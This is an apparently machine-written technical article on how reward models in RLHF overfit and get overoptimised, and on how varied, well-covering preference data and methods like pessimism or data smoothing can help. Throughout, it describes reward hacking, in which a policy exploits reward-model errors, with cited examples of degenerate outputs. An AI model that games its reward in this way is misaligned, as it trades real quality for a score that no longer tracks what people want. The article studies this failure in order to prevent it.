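# Diverse preference data as a defence against reward-model overfitting

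## What a reward model learns and how it overfits

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt (the request given to a language model) and a response, and returns a single number, or score, which should be higher the better people would find the response. Developers train it on preference pairs, each of which contains two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. They then train a language model to write responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

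A reward model learns from a limited set of human comparisons, then scores many responses that nobody will ever label. If the comparisons cover few kinds of request or response, its scores elsewhere can be badly wrong, and a language model trained to raise the score will drift towards responses that it wrongly scores highly. One proposed defence is to make the preference data more varied. Measuring whether this improves accuracy on a benchmark is easy, but testing whether it also makes the reward model harder to exploit requires a full training run and an independent standard to check the result against.

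RLHF is now only one part of a model's training after pretraining. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it beside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Preference training handles the remaining tasks, where quality is a matter of style and judgement that no program can check.

### The training pipeline

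Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the pipeline to one task, summarising Reddit posts. They started with a language model already trained to imitate human-written summaries. For each post they gathered several summaries, some from the model in training, some from its starting version or simpler baselines, and one by the post's author. Hired labellers compared two summaries at a time and picked the better one. The researchers then trained a reward model on these choices, using a copy of the language model with an added output layer that returns a single number.

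The last step was to train the policy, as the language model being optimised is usually called. The policy writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring summaries more likely. The researchers could then collect labels on the new policy's summaries and repeat the process.

The policy does not train on the raw score. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

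reward(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and r is the reward model's score. π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current policy and the starting model give to the response, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the policy has moved from the starting model. Their final policies used λ = 0.05, so a summary that had become ten times as likely as before lost 0.05 × ln 10, or about 0.12 points. The penalty keeps the policy from settling on a single kind of output. It also keeps the policy's summaries close to those in the reward model's training data, on the assumption that scores are less reliable further from that data.

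Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the standard proof that, at the exact optimum of this objective, a response's probability is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ). Errors in the score therefore affect the probability exponentially. Overrating one response by one point multiplies its odds against a correctly scored response by e² (about 7) when λ = 0.5 and by e⁴ (about 55) when λ = 0.25. The penalty is the same whether a change exploits a mistake or improves the answer.

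### From a label to a score

Labellers make choices and a reward model returns numbers, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wide gap gives near-certainty. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labeller's actual choice:

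loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Take a prompt that asks for a short email turning down a job offer. Response A is brief and polite, response B rambles, and an early version of the reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the formula puts the chance that a person prefers A at σ(0.8) = 0.69. If the labeller picks A, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37, and the update widens the gap a little. Once the gap reaches 3, the loss is 0.05 and further updates from this pair barely change the model. If the labeller had picked B at the original gap of 0.8, the loss would have been 1.17, and the update would have pushed in the opposite direction more than twice as strongly.

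The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both leaves it unchanged, and Zhao points out that the same is true of any constant that depends only on the prompt. A score of 1.2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and the data do not determine how good answers to different prompts should compare.

A label also doesn't record why the labeller chose an answer. In Zhao's example, a labeller compares two answers to a medical question and picks the cautious one over a shorter one that omits a vital caveat. The reward model could fit that label by raising its scores for caution or for length. Only other pairs, in which caution and length don't go together, can determine which it learns.

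### Two failures under one name

Researchers use "overfitting" for two different problems with reward models, and fixing one does not necessarily fix the other.

Reward-model overfitting sometimes means poor accuracy on pairs outside the training set. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) calls this reward overfitting. Its familiar symptom is a loss on held-out pairs that gets worse after one pass through the training data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its early assistant InstructGPT, reports overfitting within the first pass. Labellers ranked several responses to each prompt, and each ranking yielded a comparison for every possible pair (six for four responses, for example). When the team shuffled all these comparisons into one pool, even a single pass made the reward model overfit, because comparisons from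 the same labelling task are strongly correlated. The team had to process all the comparisons from a prompt together. Six comparisons among four responses to one prompt provide much less information than six comparisons from six prompts, so a count of pairs overstates how much information a dataset contains.

The other failure, overoptimisation, appears only when somebody trains a policy against the reward model. Up to a point, higher scores go with better responses, but past that point the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. Overoptimisation is the measurable form of reward hacking, in which a policy scores high by exploiting flaws in the reward rather than by producing better work. Lambert's lectures distinguish it from overfitting by what is measured. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on held-out ones, whereas in overoptimisation the proxy diverges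 from the true objective.

Stiennon and colleagues gave an early demonstration with human judges. They trained policies against one reward model of 1.3 billion parameters, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions until the two were anti-correlated. (The paper's caption describes this as a policy that "eventually overfits", which is how the two meanings of the word get mixed.) At a KL of 250 nats, the policy's summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post, but in strange, formulaic English. For a post by a man of 28 who wanted to learn gymnastics, the summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a roommate's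 rent and a job search followed the same pattern, in which somebody "stubbornly" does something "despite tried reasonable compromise".

A likely reason is that the reward model's training data contained nothing resembling what a policy writes at 250 nats from its starting model. The reward model was trained on about 47,000 labels. According to the researchers' list of source policies, none of the optimised policies that supplied summaries for those labels had moved more than 3.2 nats. This evidence comes from one project's records, though, and not from a controlled test of the data.

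Zhu and colleagues show that the two failures can have a common cause, using an example with three possible responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the good response with one of the bad ones a thousand times and with the other only once. Under Bradley–Terry, the single comparison favours the bad response with probability 0.27. If it does, the loss keeps falling as that response's score rises without limit, because no other comparison includes it. The reward model is then wrong about unseen comparisons of that pair, and a policy optimised against it with no effective KL limit converges on the bad response, whose true reward is 0.

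A reward model can do well on held-out pairs and still fail on what the optimised policy writes, because held-out pairs usually come from the same prompts and models as the training pairs. Zhao calls the difference between the error rates on held-out pairs and on the policy's outputs the reward model's generalisation gap. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on the pairs with no separate reward model, but according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), it degrades in a similar way once the policy has moved far enough from its starting point.

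### Diversity and coverage

Diversity is how varied the training pairs are, while coverage is how well they represent the prompts and responses the reward model will have to score. The distinction matters for a narrow product, for example, although people often treat the words as synonyms.

Suppose a company builds an assistant that only finds bugs in Python code. Preference pairs about recipes, sonnets, travel plans and tenancy law would be very diverse but would cover almost nothing the assistant's users ask. Pairs about Python debugging alone, with every response drawn from the company's own model, would cover the job well despite having very little diversity.

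For a general-purpose assistant, the difference is smaller for prompts, because users ask for nearly everything and a diverse set of prompts is a reasonable bet on covering their requests. Responses are harder to cover because the pairs have to cover whatever the policy writes, and that changes during training. Pairs that cover the policy's responses at the start of training may not cover its responses at the end, which can look like the gymnastics summary.

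Gaps in a reward model's training data do not always make it less accurate. Stiennon and colleagues tested their Reddit-trained reward models on summaries of news articles, which the training data did not contain. The larger model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time and the smaller one 62.4%, while labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. This is good evidence that a preference for decent summaries carries over to new source material. However, the task was still summarisation, and the summaries came from a model that nobody had optimised against the reward, so the result is little evidence of how reliable the scores remain under optimisation.

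### The gold-reward simulation

Finding where overoptimisation begins requires reliable evaluations of the policy at many points in its training, and human labels are too expensive to collect that often. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced a solution that later studies have reused. They replaced the human labellers with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold model. It compared pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions and always labelled the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked both the proxy reward, which the optimisation was raising directly, and the gold reward, which it was supposed to raise.

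They optimised with reinforcement learning and with best-of-N, which samples N responses from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-N produces little KL divergence from the original model, only 5.9 nats at N = 1,000 by the formula log N − (N − 1)/N. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence for the same gain, so a KL figure from one method is of little use in judging the other.

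"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tested the effect of data by training 12-million-parameter proxy reward models on different numbers of comparisons. For best-of-N, it also tested every combination of model size and data size. More data gave higher gold reward and less overoptimisation. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size performed barely better than chance.

Repeating old comparisons did not make up for a lack of new ones. Gao and colleagues tested whether small datasets simply gave the proxy too few training steps by running four passes over 2,000 comparisons, which takes as many steps as one pass over 8,000. A proxy that guesses at random has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss on held-out pairs to 0.686, four passes to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons to 0.655. Gold reward did not improve with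 the repeats but rose substantially with the new pairs. The contrast is probably larger than it would be at other dataset sizes, because they chose sizes on either side of the steepest improvement.

The best-known product of the study is a formula for gold reward under reinforcement learning:

R = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL

R is the gain over the starting policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. α determines how fast gold reward rises early on, and β determines how strongly further movement reduces it. The peak is at log d = α/β − 1, where the reward is βd. In the best-of-N formula, β multiplies d instead of log d.

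The location and height of the reward peak depend strongly on β. With hypothetical values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the reward peaks at 1.79, where log d is 1.5 and the KL is about 20. Lowering β to 0.3 moves the peak to a KL of about 106 and raises the reward there to 3.09.

| KL (nats) | Gold reward, β = 0.4 | Gold reward, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.52 | 1.70 |
| 20 | 1.79 | 2.46 |
| 50 | 1.54 | 2.92 |
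| 106 | 0.69 | 3.09 |
| 200 | −0.84 | 2.90 |

Cutting β by a quarter allows about five times as much KL before reward peaks, and raises the best attainable reward by about 70%. A developer who stopped training at 5 nats would hardly notice which of the two reward models was in use. By 200 nats, however, the one with the higher β would have pushed reward below its starting point.

Gao and colleagues found that, under reinforcement learning, larger proxies had a lower β and nearly the same α. The coefficients changed less regularly with the amount of data than with proxy size. They expected most of the effect measured by β to come from responses outside the proxy's training distribution, where, for example, longer answers are no longer better. If they are right, data that covers those responses should lower β. But this is an interpretation of a fitted curve, and they did not test it by changing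 what the data covered. A KL penalty did not improve the curve in their runs. It made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as stopping early would, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

The gold standard in the simulation is itself a reward model, so the setup measures how far a proxy departs from its labeller but not how far the labeller departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and one of their published samples illustrates it. The prompt was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? With N = 10, best-of-N returned the correct answer, "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With N = 100, the proxy's highest-scoring answer was a sentence about a tornado, which the gold model scored at −0.34, an example of overoptimisation. With N = 30,000, it was a sentence about a pothole, which the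 gold model scored at 0.55, above the correct answer.

They also varied only the amount of data, not its variety. The 8,000 comparisons that beat 2,000 came from the same pool of instructions and the same source of responses. The larger sample presumably contained more distinct prompts as well as more pairs, and the study gives no way to tell which of the two caused the improvement.

A much newer study using the same method also fails to separate the amount of data from its variety. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found the law for data size that Gao and colleagues had not. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the best gold reward a policy could reach grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square-root term by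 only about 40%. But Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, at 300 pairs each, so the number of pairs and the breadth of prompts grew together, from two prompts in the smallest training set to a thousand in the largest. Every response also came from a single model. Isolating the effect of variety would require holding the number of pairs fixed and changing what is in them.

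## Why gaps in the data get exploited

Suppose a prompt has one good response and 200 poor ones. Labellers compare each poor response with the good one once and pick the wrong one 10% of the time, so about 20 of the poor responses come out ahead. A reward model that fits these labels still ranks 90% of the poor responses correctly, which would be a very good result on a benchmark that averages over all 200. But a policy trained to maximise the reward model's score will learn to produce one of the 20 misranked responses, because they have the highest scores, and this would happen even if only one were misranked.

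If each poor response is compared three times and the majority decides, the chance of ranking it wrongly falls to 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%, which leaves about 5.6 overrated responses. How much these extra labels help depends on how strong the optimisation is. The table gives the chance that a search through 10 or 100 of the poor responses finds at least one that scores above the good one.

| Labels per response | Overrated responses, out of 200 | Chance of finding one among 10 | Chance of finding one among 100 |
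|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 5.6 | 25% | 94% |
| 5 | 1.7 | 8% | 58% |
| 7 | 0.5 | 3% | 24% |

With three labels per response, a search through 10 responses usually finds no overrated response to exploit, but a search through 100 nearly always finds one. Seven labels per response would require 1,400 comparisons for a single prompt, and a search through 100 would still find an overrated response about a quarter of the time. The 10% error rate is also optimistic, because under the Bradley–Terry formula a response that is one point worse wins 27% of the time. At that rate, using three labels instead of one only reduces the number of overrated responses from 54 to 36.

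Repeating labels also leaves less of the budget for covering new responses. With 600 comparisons, a developer can label 600 responses once or 200 responses three times. If the policy can produce 600 poor responses, labelling each of them once leaves about 60 overrated. Labelling 200 of them three times leaves about 5.6 of those overrated, but the other 400 have no labels. If the reward model gives those 400 low scores, repeating labels was the better choice. If it scores them arbitrarily and half land above the good response, about 206 are overrated in total, and labelling each response once would have been better. The value of breadth therefore depends on how the reward model scores unlabelled responses.

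The example assumes that training continues until the scores fit every label. Zhu and colleagues proved that after a single gradient step from equal scores, the gap between two responses' scores is proportional to the difference in their net wins (wins minus losses). In the example with one label each, the good response has 180 wins and 20 losses, or 160 net wins, while an overrated response has 1. A reward model stopped after this step would rank them correctly, which helps explain why developers get good results from a single pass over the data. Stopping this early also penalises any response that labellers rarely saw, however good it is.

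### Type I and Type II reward hacking

In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) named two types of reward hacking that can result from sparse data. In Type I, a poor response with few comparisons looks better than it is, and the policy shifts towards it. In Type II, a good response with few comparisons looks worse than it is, and training causes a policy that already produced it to stop doing so.

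They proved that direct preference optimisation and several of its relatives suffer from both. The proof for Type I uses three possible responses with true rewards between 0 and 1. The best response appears in more than half of the data, and the KL divergence between the best available policy and the starting model is bounded. Even so, the trained policy falls more than 0.15 short of the best available one with a probability of at least 1/(e(1 + e)), or about 10%.

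If a dataset contains, on average, one comparison of a particular pair, that pair appears exactly once about 37% of the time. With a one-point gap in reward, a comparison gets the wrong label 27% of the time, so the chance that the pair appears exactly once and is mislabelled is about 10%. Enlarging the dataset doesn't help if the pair becomes proportionally rarer, as can happen when a developer collects more of the same kind of data.

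The standard protection is the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near its starting model. It fails against Type I because a score's reliability depends on how close the response is to the preference data, and the starting model may readily produce responses that the data barely cover. If the starting model gives each of three responses a probability of one third, moving all the probability to any one of them gives a KL divergence of log 3, or about 1.1 nats. The penalty is therefore the same whether that response has a thousand comparisons behind it or only one.

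The two distances agree when the starting model generated the responses in the preference data. Rashidinejad and Tian point out that an earlier guarantee for one of the methods they tested, a version of direct preference optimisation with a stronger penalty, relies on this condition. Developers often break it by reusing datasets of other models' responses. Adding responses from many models for variety can therefore broaden coverage while weakening the link between the penalty and the data.

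The Type II result starts with a policy that is already the best available. Training it on a dataset that rarely includes the best response makes it worse by more than 0.1, again with a probability of at least 10%. Adding a term that trains the policy to imitate the preferred responses does not prevent this. A dataset with a wide variety of mediocre and bad responses could still cause this failure, because it includes too few good ones.

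### Low average error and large losses

A reward model with a very small average error can still badly mislead a policy. Suppose it scores every response correctly except one, which it overrates by a full point, and the starting model produces that response once in 10,000 samples. The root-mean-square error over the starting model's responses is then 0.01. For a policy that always produces the overrated response, the error is 1, a hundred times as large, yet the policy's KL divergence from the starting model is only log 10,000, or 9.2 nats. A held-out test set drawn from the starting model would need thousands of samples to have a decent chance of including the mistake.

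Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, worked out how much coverage is needed to rule out such losses. They measured coverage by the ratio π(y | x)/π₀(y | x), which is how many times more likely response y to prompt x is under a policy π than under the starting model π₀. In their setting, the starting model also generates the responses in the preference data, so a high ratio means the policy relies on responses the data rarely contain. If the ratio never exceeds C, the trained policy's shortfall is at most proportional to C√ε, where ε is the reward's mean squared error on the starting model's responses.

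Offline and online methods need this limit to hold over different sets of policies. An offline method, such as direct preference optimisation, trains only on the stored pairs. It can have a guarantee only if C caps the ratio for every possible policy, a condition called global coverage. In practice, the starting model must give every response to every prompt some minimum probability. Online methods, such as ordinary RLHF, sample responses from the policy during training and score them with the reward model, without collecting new human labels. Their KL penalty applies to these sampled responses, so C only has to cap the ratio for policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting model.

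The counterexample for offline methods has three responses, and the starting model produces only the first two. Direct preference optimisation defines a reward implicitly, through the probabilities that the policy gives to responses. If this implicit reward is too low by a small amount e on both of the first two responses, their probabilities shrink by a factor of exp(−e/λ), where λ is the strength of the KL penalty. The lost probability must go to the third response, which does not appear in the data. With λ = 0.1, an error of 0.01 sends 9.5% of the policy's output there, and an error of 0.1 sends 63%. The theorem gives the resulting loss as infinite, but only because of the KL term in the objective. The third response might be acceptable, but nothing in training prevents it from being terrible.

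The online guarantee is weaker than it first appears. It requires the reward model's scores to stay between −B and B, which developers can arrange by clipping or normalising them. The policy then stays within 2B/λ nats of the starting model. With B = 5 and λ = 0.05, the limit is 200 nats, and a reward model would have to be reliable over an enormous range of responses to satisfy the condition. Even a modest KL limit permits very large ratios. By Song and colleagues' formula, a policy within 10 nats could produce, half the time, a response that the starting model produces roughly once in a billion samples. They conclude that a bounded KL is not enough by itself and have to assume that C is reasonably small.

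Their experiments support the practical side of the argument. They added a KL penalty, computed on the policy's own samples, to direct preference optimisation. This raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate on Reddit summaries from 44% to 50%, as judged by GPT-4, and reduced its KL from 69 to 49 nats. The penalty needed no new labels. The method still did worse than full online reinforcement learning, and the researchers acknowledge that their theory may not explain all of that gap.

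Coverage can also improve during training if labellers compare the new policy's responses. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, proved that, with large enough batches, each round of fresh labels produces a policy whose own samples cover the target better, so the next round is more informative. The number of labels needed to reach an error of ε then grows as log(1/ε), compared with 1/ε² for a learner restricted to the starting model's responses. At ε = 0.01 those factors are 4.6 and 10,000, although both multiply a coverage constant that may be very large. The proof assumes that each round's labels reflect the true preferences, so it doesn't cover a policy repeatedly trained on labels from the same flawed AI judge.

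### Pessimism about thin data

A developer can leave the gaps unfilled and make the policy avoid them. In bandit theory, the study of repeated choices with uncertain payoffs, the usual method is pessimism, which subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each estimated score. The allowance is larger where there is less data. In the opening example, a response that won its only comparison would have much more subtracted from its score than one that won 180 out of 200.

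Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved how much difference pessimism can make. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response, so learning it means estimating the weights. With the usual training loss, the estimation error on the comparisons that the data contain shrinks as the data grow. Yet in one case with only four possible responses, a policy that maximises the estimated reward averages at least 0.1 less reward than the optimal policy, however large the dataset. In the same case and from the same data, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

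Pessimism also reduces the coverage that a dataset needs. The bound for the pessimistic policy depends on how well the data cover the best policy's responses. Bad responses can remain uncovered, because the policy avoids responses with little data. A developer who could apply pessimism properly would therefore want many examples of good responses and have less reason to sample widely among bad ones. However, a pessimistic policy can't find a good response that the data don't cover.

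Nobody has an exact way to apply pessimism to a large neural network. It requires a confidence interval for the score of every response, which is hard to estimate and takes a lot of computation, and the theory also needs the scores to be bounded. In a later simulation with unbounded scores, Zhu and colleagues found that pessimism prevented neither overfitting nor overoptimisation. Their alternative, iterative data smoothing, gradually replaces each label with the reward model's current prediction. Frequently compared pairs keep enough influence to set the scores, while the labels of rare pairs drift towards one half before they can distort the scores much.

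They tested it on a public dataset of conversations, with a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies of up to 3 billion parameters. Ordinary and smoothed proxies were trained on the same pairs. Policies trained against ordinary proxies began to overoptimise within a few thousand steps, while gold reward kept rising for policies trained against smoothed ones. Fitting the existing labels less aggressively may therefore avoid some of the damage attributed to narrow data.

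### A ceiling on what comparisons can buy

The results so far establish when a policy can fail. Aouad and colleagues proved a limit on how well it can do, given a number of comparisons and a KL budget:

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The gain is the rise in average gold reward over the starting policy. σ is the standard deviation of gold reward across responses, K is the KL budget in nats, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. p measures the overlap between prompts, and so how much labels collected for one prompt can help with another.

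The proof treats each response's reward as an independent draw from a normal distribution and sets two upper bounds on the gain. The first comes from the KL budget. The starting policy's choice doesn't depend on the rewards, so the reward it receives is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. By a standard inequality from information theory, a policy that moves K nats from the starting policy can raise the average reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. Minimising this over t gives a bound of σ√(2K).

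The second ceiling comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Given the labels, every other response has an expected reward of μ, so choosing one brings no expected gain. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to the current prompt. Even a policy that knew their exact rewards could only pick the best one. Because the rewards are normally distributed, the expected reward of that choice exceeds μ by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

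With p = 0.01 and M = 10,000, about 200 of the compared responses are relevant to a typical prompt, and the ceiling is σ√(2 log 201), or 3.26σ. Ten times as many comparisons make about 2,000 responses relevant and raise the ceiling to 3.90σ, so a tenfold increase in labelling costs gains at most 0.64σ. The policy would also need KL budgets of at least 5.3 and 7.6 nats to reach these ceilings, so a KL budget that grows much faster than log(pM) invites overoptimisation. A related model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) has the more pessimistic implication that a safe proxy for a highly capable agent would need an impractical amount of preference information.

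The formula includes the number of comparisons but not their variety, because the model already assumes variety. It makes each response relevant to a prompt independently, with the same probability p, so every prompt has about 200 relevant responses. Suppose instead that all 20,000 compared responses suit the same 1% of prompts and no others. The average number of relevant responses per prompt is still 200, but the policy can now gain at most 4.45σ on 1% of prompts and nothing on the rest, for an average of 0.04σ instead of 3.26σ. This example departs from the theorem's conditions but uses the same reasoning, and it gives a much stronger argument for covering many kinds of prompt than the formula does.

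The theory gives less guidance on whether to label many responses once or a few responses repeatedly. To show that a policy can come close to the ceiling, Aouad and colleagues used a narrow design in which labellers compare every pair among about √(2M) responses. In the limit of large budgets, this design achieves at least 1/√2 of the ceiling, but at realistic budgets it can fall much further short. With p = 0.01 and M = 100,000, it covers 447 responses, of which four or five are relevant to a typical prompt. The best of four or five normal draws is only about 1.1σ above average.

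The experiment tested how the best achievable gold reward depends on M, using best-of-N on 8,192 sampled responses to each of 128 new prompts to find the peak. For the smallest proxy, the predicted form, the square root of log M, explained 99.2% of the variation across ten training-set sizes, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the predicted form. With the two larger proxies and noiseless labels, the predicted form fitted significantly better than log M.

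The fit is good evidence of steeply diminishing returns. It held up reasonably well when the researchers randomly reversed a third of the labels, and the gold rewards in their data were visibly not normal, so the result doesn't seem to depend on normality. But we can't use it to estimate the value of breadth, because the number of prompts grew along with the number of pairs, and the researchers never varied or measured p. They also selected or reweighted samples from the fixed starting model instead of training a policy with reinforcement learning, so every response in the experiment was of a kind that the starting model would write.

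### When responses share features

Several of these arguments assume that a label on one response provides no information about any other. Real reward models start from pretrained language models, which represent similar responses in similar ways, so a label on one response also changes the scores of similar ones.

Song and colleagues simulated training on responses with and without shared features. In the first simulation, 100 responses shared 16 underlying features, and the training pairs covered only 50 of the responses, excluding the best one. Both reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation raised the best response's probability, because the covered responses were enough to determine the value of every feature. In the second, 500 responses shared no features, and the data covered half of them. Direct preference optimisation shifted probability to the uncovered half, with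 no information about which of those responses were good.

Suppose the 600 poor responses in the opening example fall into 20 kinds of 30, and the reward model gives one score to each kind. The developer can get 30 labels per kind by labelling all 600 responses once, or by choosing ten of each kind and labelling those 200 three times. With 30 labels and a 10% error rate, the chance that the majority is wrong is below one in ten million, so random mistakes matter little under either plan. The main risk is that a kind has no labels, because the reward model could then misjudge all 30 of its responses.

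Coverage here means coverage of features. In the analysis by Zhu and colleagues of rewards built from known features, the data matter only through the differences between the two responses in each pair. Ten thousand pairs in which both answers are equally cautious provide no information about the value of caution, however varied their topics. The two responses in a pair must therefore differ in the respects the reward model needs to learn. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves that, if the data cover the features, the trained policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. It also warns that people could underestimate alignment errors if they apply such guarantees where the model of reward is wrong.

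How much a reward model benefits from shared features depends on its design. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary reward models with the implicit ones used in direct preference optimisation. Ordinary models compute a score from the language model's internal representation, while implicit models compute it from the probabilities of the words. The researchers trained both kinds on the same pairs, starting from the same six language models. Ordinary models were usually more accurate when the test responses were paraphrased or translated. In an implicit model, raising the score of one response may leave the score of a differently worded response with the same meaning unchanged, or lower it. Treating responses as separate items therefore describes implicit models better than ordinary ones. On mathematics and code, which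 were new subjects for the models, implicit models did as well or better, so a good internal representation does not guarantee that a reward model will generalise to every sort of gap.

The theory of shared features has its own doubtful assumption, that the features are known and fixed. But training a reward model usually adjusts the whole network, so the features depend on the preference data, and there is no formula for checking in advance that a dataset covers them.

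Shared features also make systematic mistakes more harmful. The calculations above assume that labellers err at random, so repeated labels cancel the errors. If the 20 poor responses won because they sounded confident and labellers consistently favour confidence, taking the majority of three labels will still leave all 20 overrated. The reward model will also learn to give higher scores to confident responses, including thousands that no labeller has seen.

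## Choosing prompts that cover what users ask

Developers can check whether a dataset's prompts cover the tasks people bring to the assistant, though they can't directly check whether the dataset covers every feature a reward model will need. They usually classify prompts by user intent, which is the task the user wants done, such as debugging code or rewriting a letter. Topic is a poor substitute because prompts on the same topic can involve different tasks. One tenant may want a lease clause explained while another wants a complaint letter drafted, and a reward model that judges explanations well may judge letters badly.

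Google estimates from its 2026 ATLAS data that conversations with AI cover activities that take up 98% of Americans' waking hours. To cover this range, a developer collects user requests, labels their intents, and compares the counts with those in the existing preference data. The developer then samples prompts for intents that are underrepresented, and removes duplicates and test items.

### From a log to a set of prompts

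Labelling prompts by intent requires a list of intents. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's workplace chatbot, merged two lists. A language model produced one from WildChat, a public log of conversations with OpenAI's models, and product managers supplied the other, which kept the categories relevant to the product. The researchers then classified one randomly chosen prompt from each conversation. They gave the classifier three other prompts from the same conversation as context, because a request like "give me 10 more" has no clear intent by itself.

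Comparing the prompts in preference datasets with what users ask can reveal gaps. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the prompts of four public preference datasets into 12 categories. Information seeking made up 37% to 51% of each dataset, while editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each made up only 2% to 6%. According to Harvard's summary of OpenAI's study of consumer ChatGPT messages, writing accounted for 40% of work-related messages in 2025, and about two-thirds of those asked for changes to existing text, such as editing, critiquing or summarising. Work-related messages were 27% of the total, so work-related requests to change existing text alone made up about 7% of all messages. The categories don't match exactly, but the datasets probably contain too little editing.

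The mix of prompts in a dataset can reasonably differ from what users ask. Maths made up 17% of one of the datasets and 29% of another, which is surely more than most users ask for. A developer might want that much because maths is hard, or much less because a program can check many of the answers without preference labels.

Prompts built from the same template can distort the counts. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found huge spikes late in WildChat's record, caused by prompts with identical templates for tasks like translation. Programs probably sent them. A filter for exact duplicates would miss such prompts because each contains a different text to translate, so the developer has to look for the shared template.

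Test items should be removed from the training data because a reward model trained on a benchmark's prompts may score better on that benchmark than it would in use. For its first Qwen language model, Alibaba removed instruction data from the pretraining mix if it shared a run of 13 tokens (words or pieces of words) with a test set the company used (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023, *Qwen Technical Report*). Matching exact runs of tokens can miss paraphrased test items.

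### Dividing the budget among intents

Suppose a log contains 20 intents. Factual questions make up 50% of requests, drafting 25% and coding 16.5%, and the other 17 intents make up 0.5% each. The developer can collect 2,000 preference pairs, one per prompt. They can sample the prompts in proportion to the log, sample evenly across intents, or set a minimum of 40 prompts for each rare intent and sample the rest in proportion to the log.

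This comparison of the plans assumes that the reward model's extra error on an intent, above what noisy labels make unavoidable, is 1/√n after n pairs, or 10 percentage points after 100 pairs. The rule is invented, but some form of diminishing returns is realistic.

| | Share of log | In proportion | Evenly | Floor of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs on factual questions | 50% | 1,000 | 100 | 721 |
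| Pairs on drafting | 25% | 500 | 100 | 361 |
| Pairs on coding | 16.5% | 330 | 100 | 238 |
| Pairs on each rare intent | 0.5% | 10 | 100 | 40 |
| Extra error on factual questions (points) | | 3.2 | 10.0 | 3.7 |
| Extra error on a rare intent (points) | | 31.6 | 10.0 | 15.8 |
| Extra error on the average request (points) | | 6.3 | 10.0 | 5.6 |

Proportional sampling leaves the reward model badly wrong on rare intents. Sampling all intents equally fixes that but triples the extra error on factual questions, which are half of what users ask. Setting a minimum for each intent halves the error on rare intents and raises the error on factual questions by only half a point.

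The floor also gives the lowest average error, because the first few pairs on an intent help most. The average error is Σ wᵢ/√nᵢ, where wᵢ is an intent's share of requests and nᵢ is its number of pairs. For a fixed total number of pairs, this is lowest when nᵢ is proportional to wᵢ^(2/3), which gives each rare intent 32 pairs. A developer worried about reward hacking might go higher, because a policy trained on prompts with a rare intent can exploit the reward model's errors there, however few users are affected. The floor matters less if intents share features, because pairs about drafting will then also improve scores for editing.

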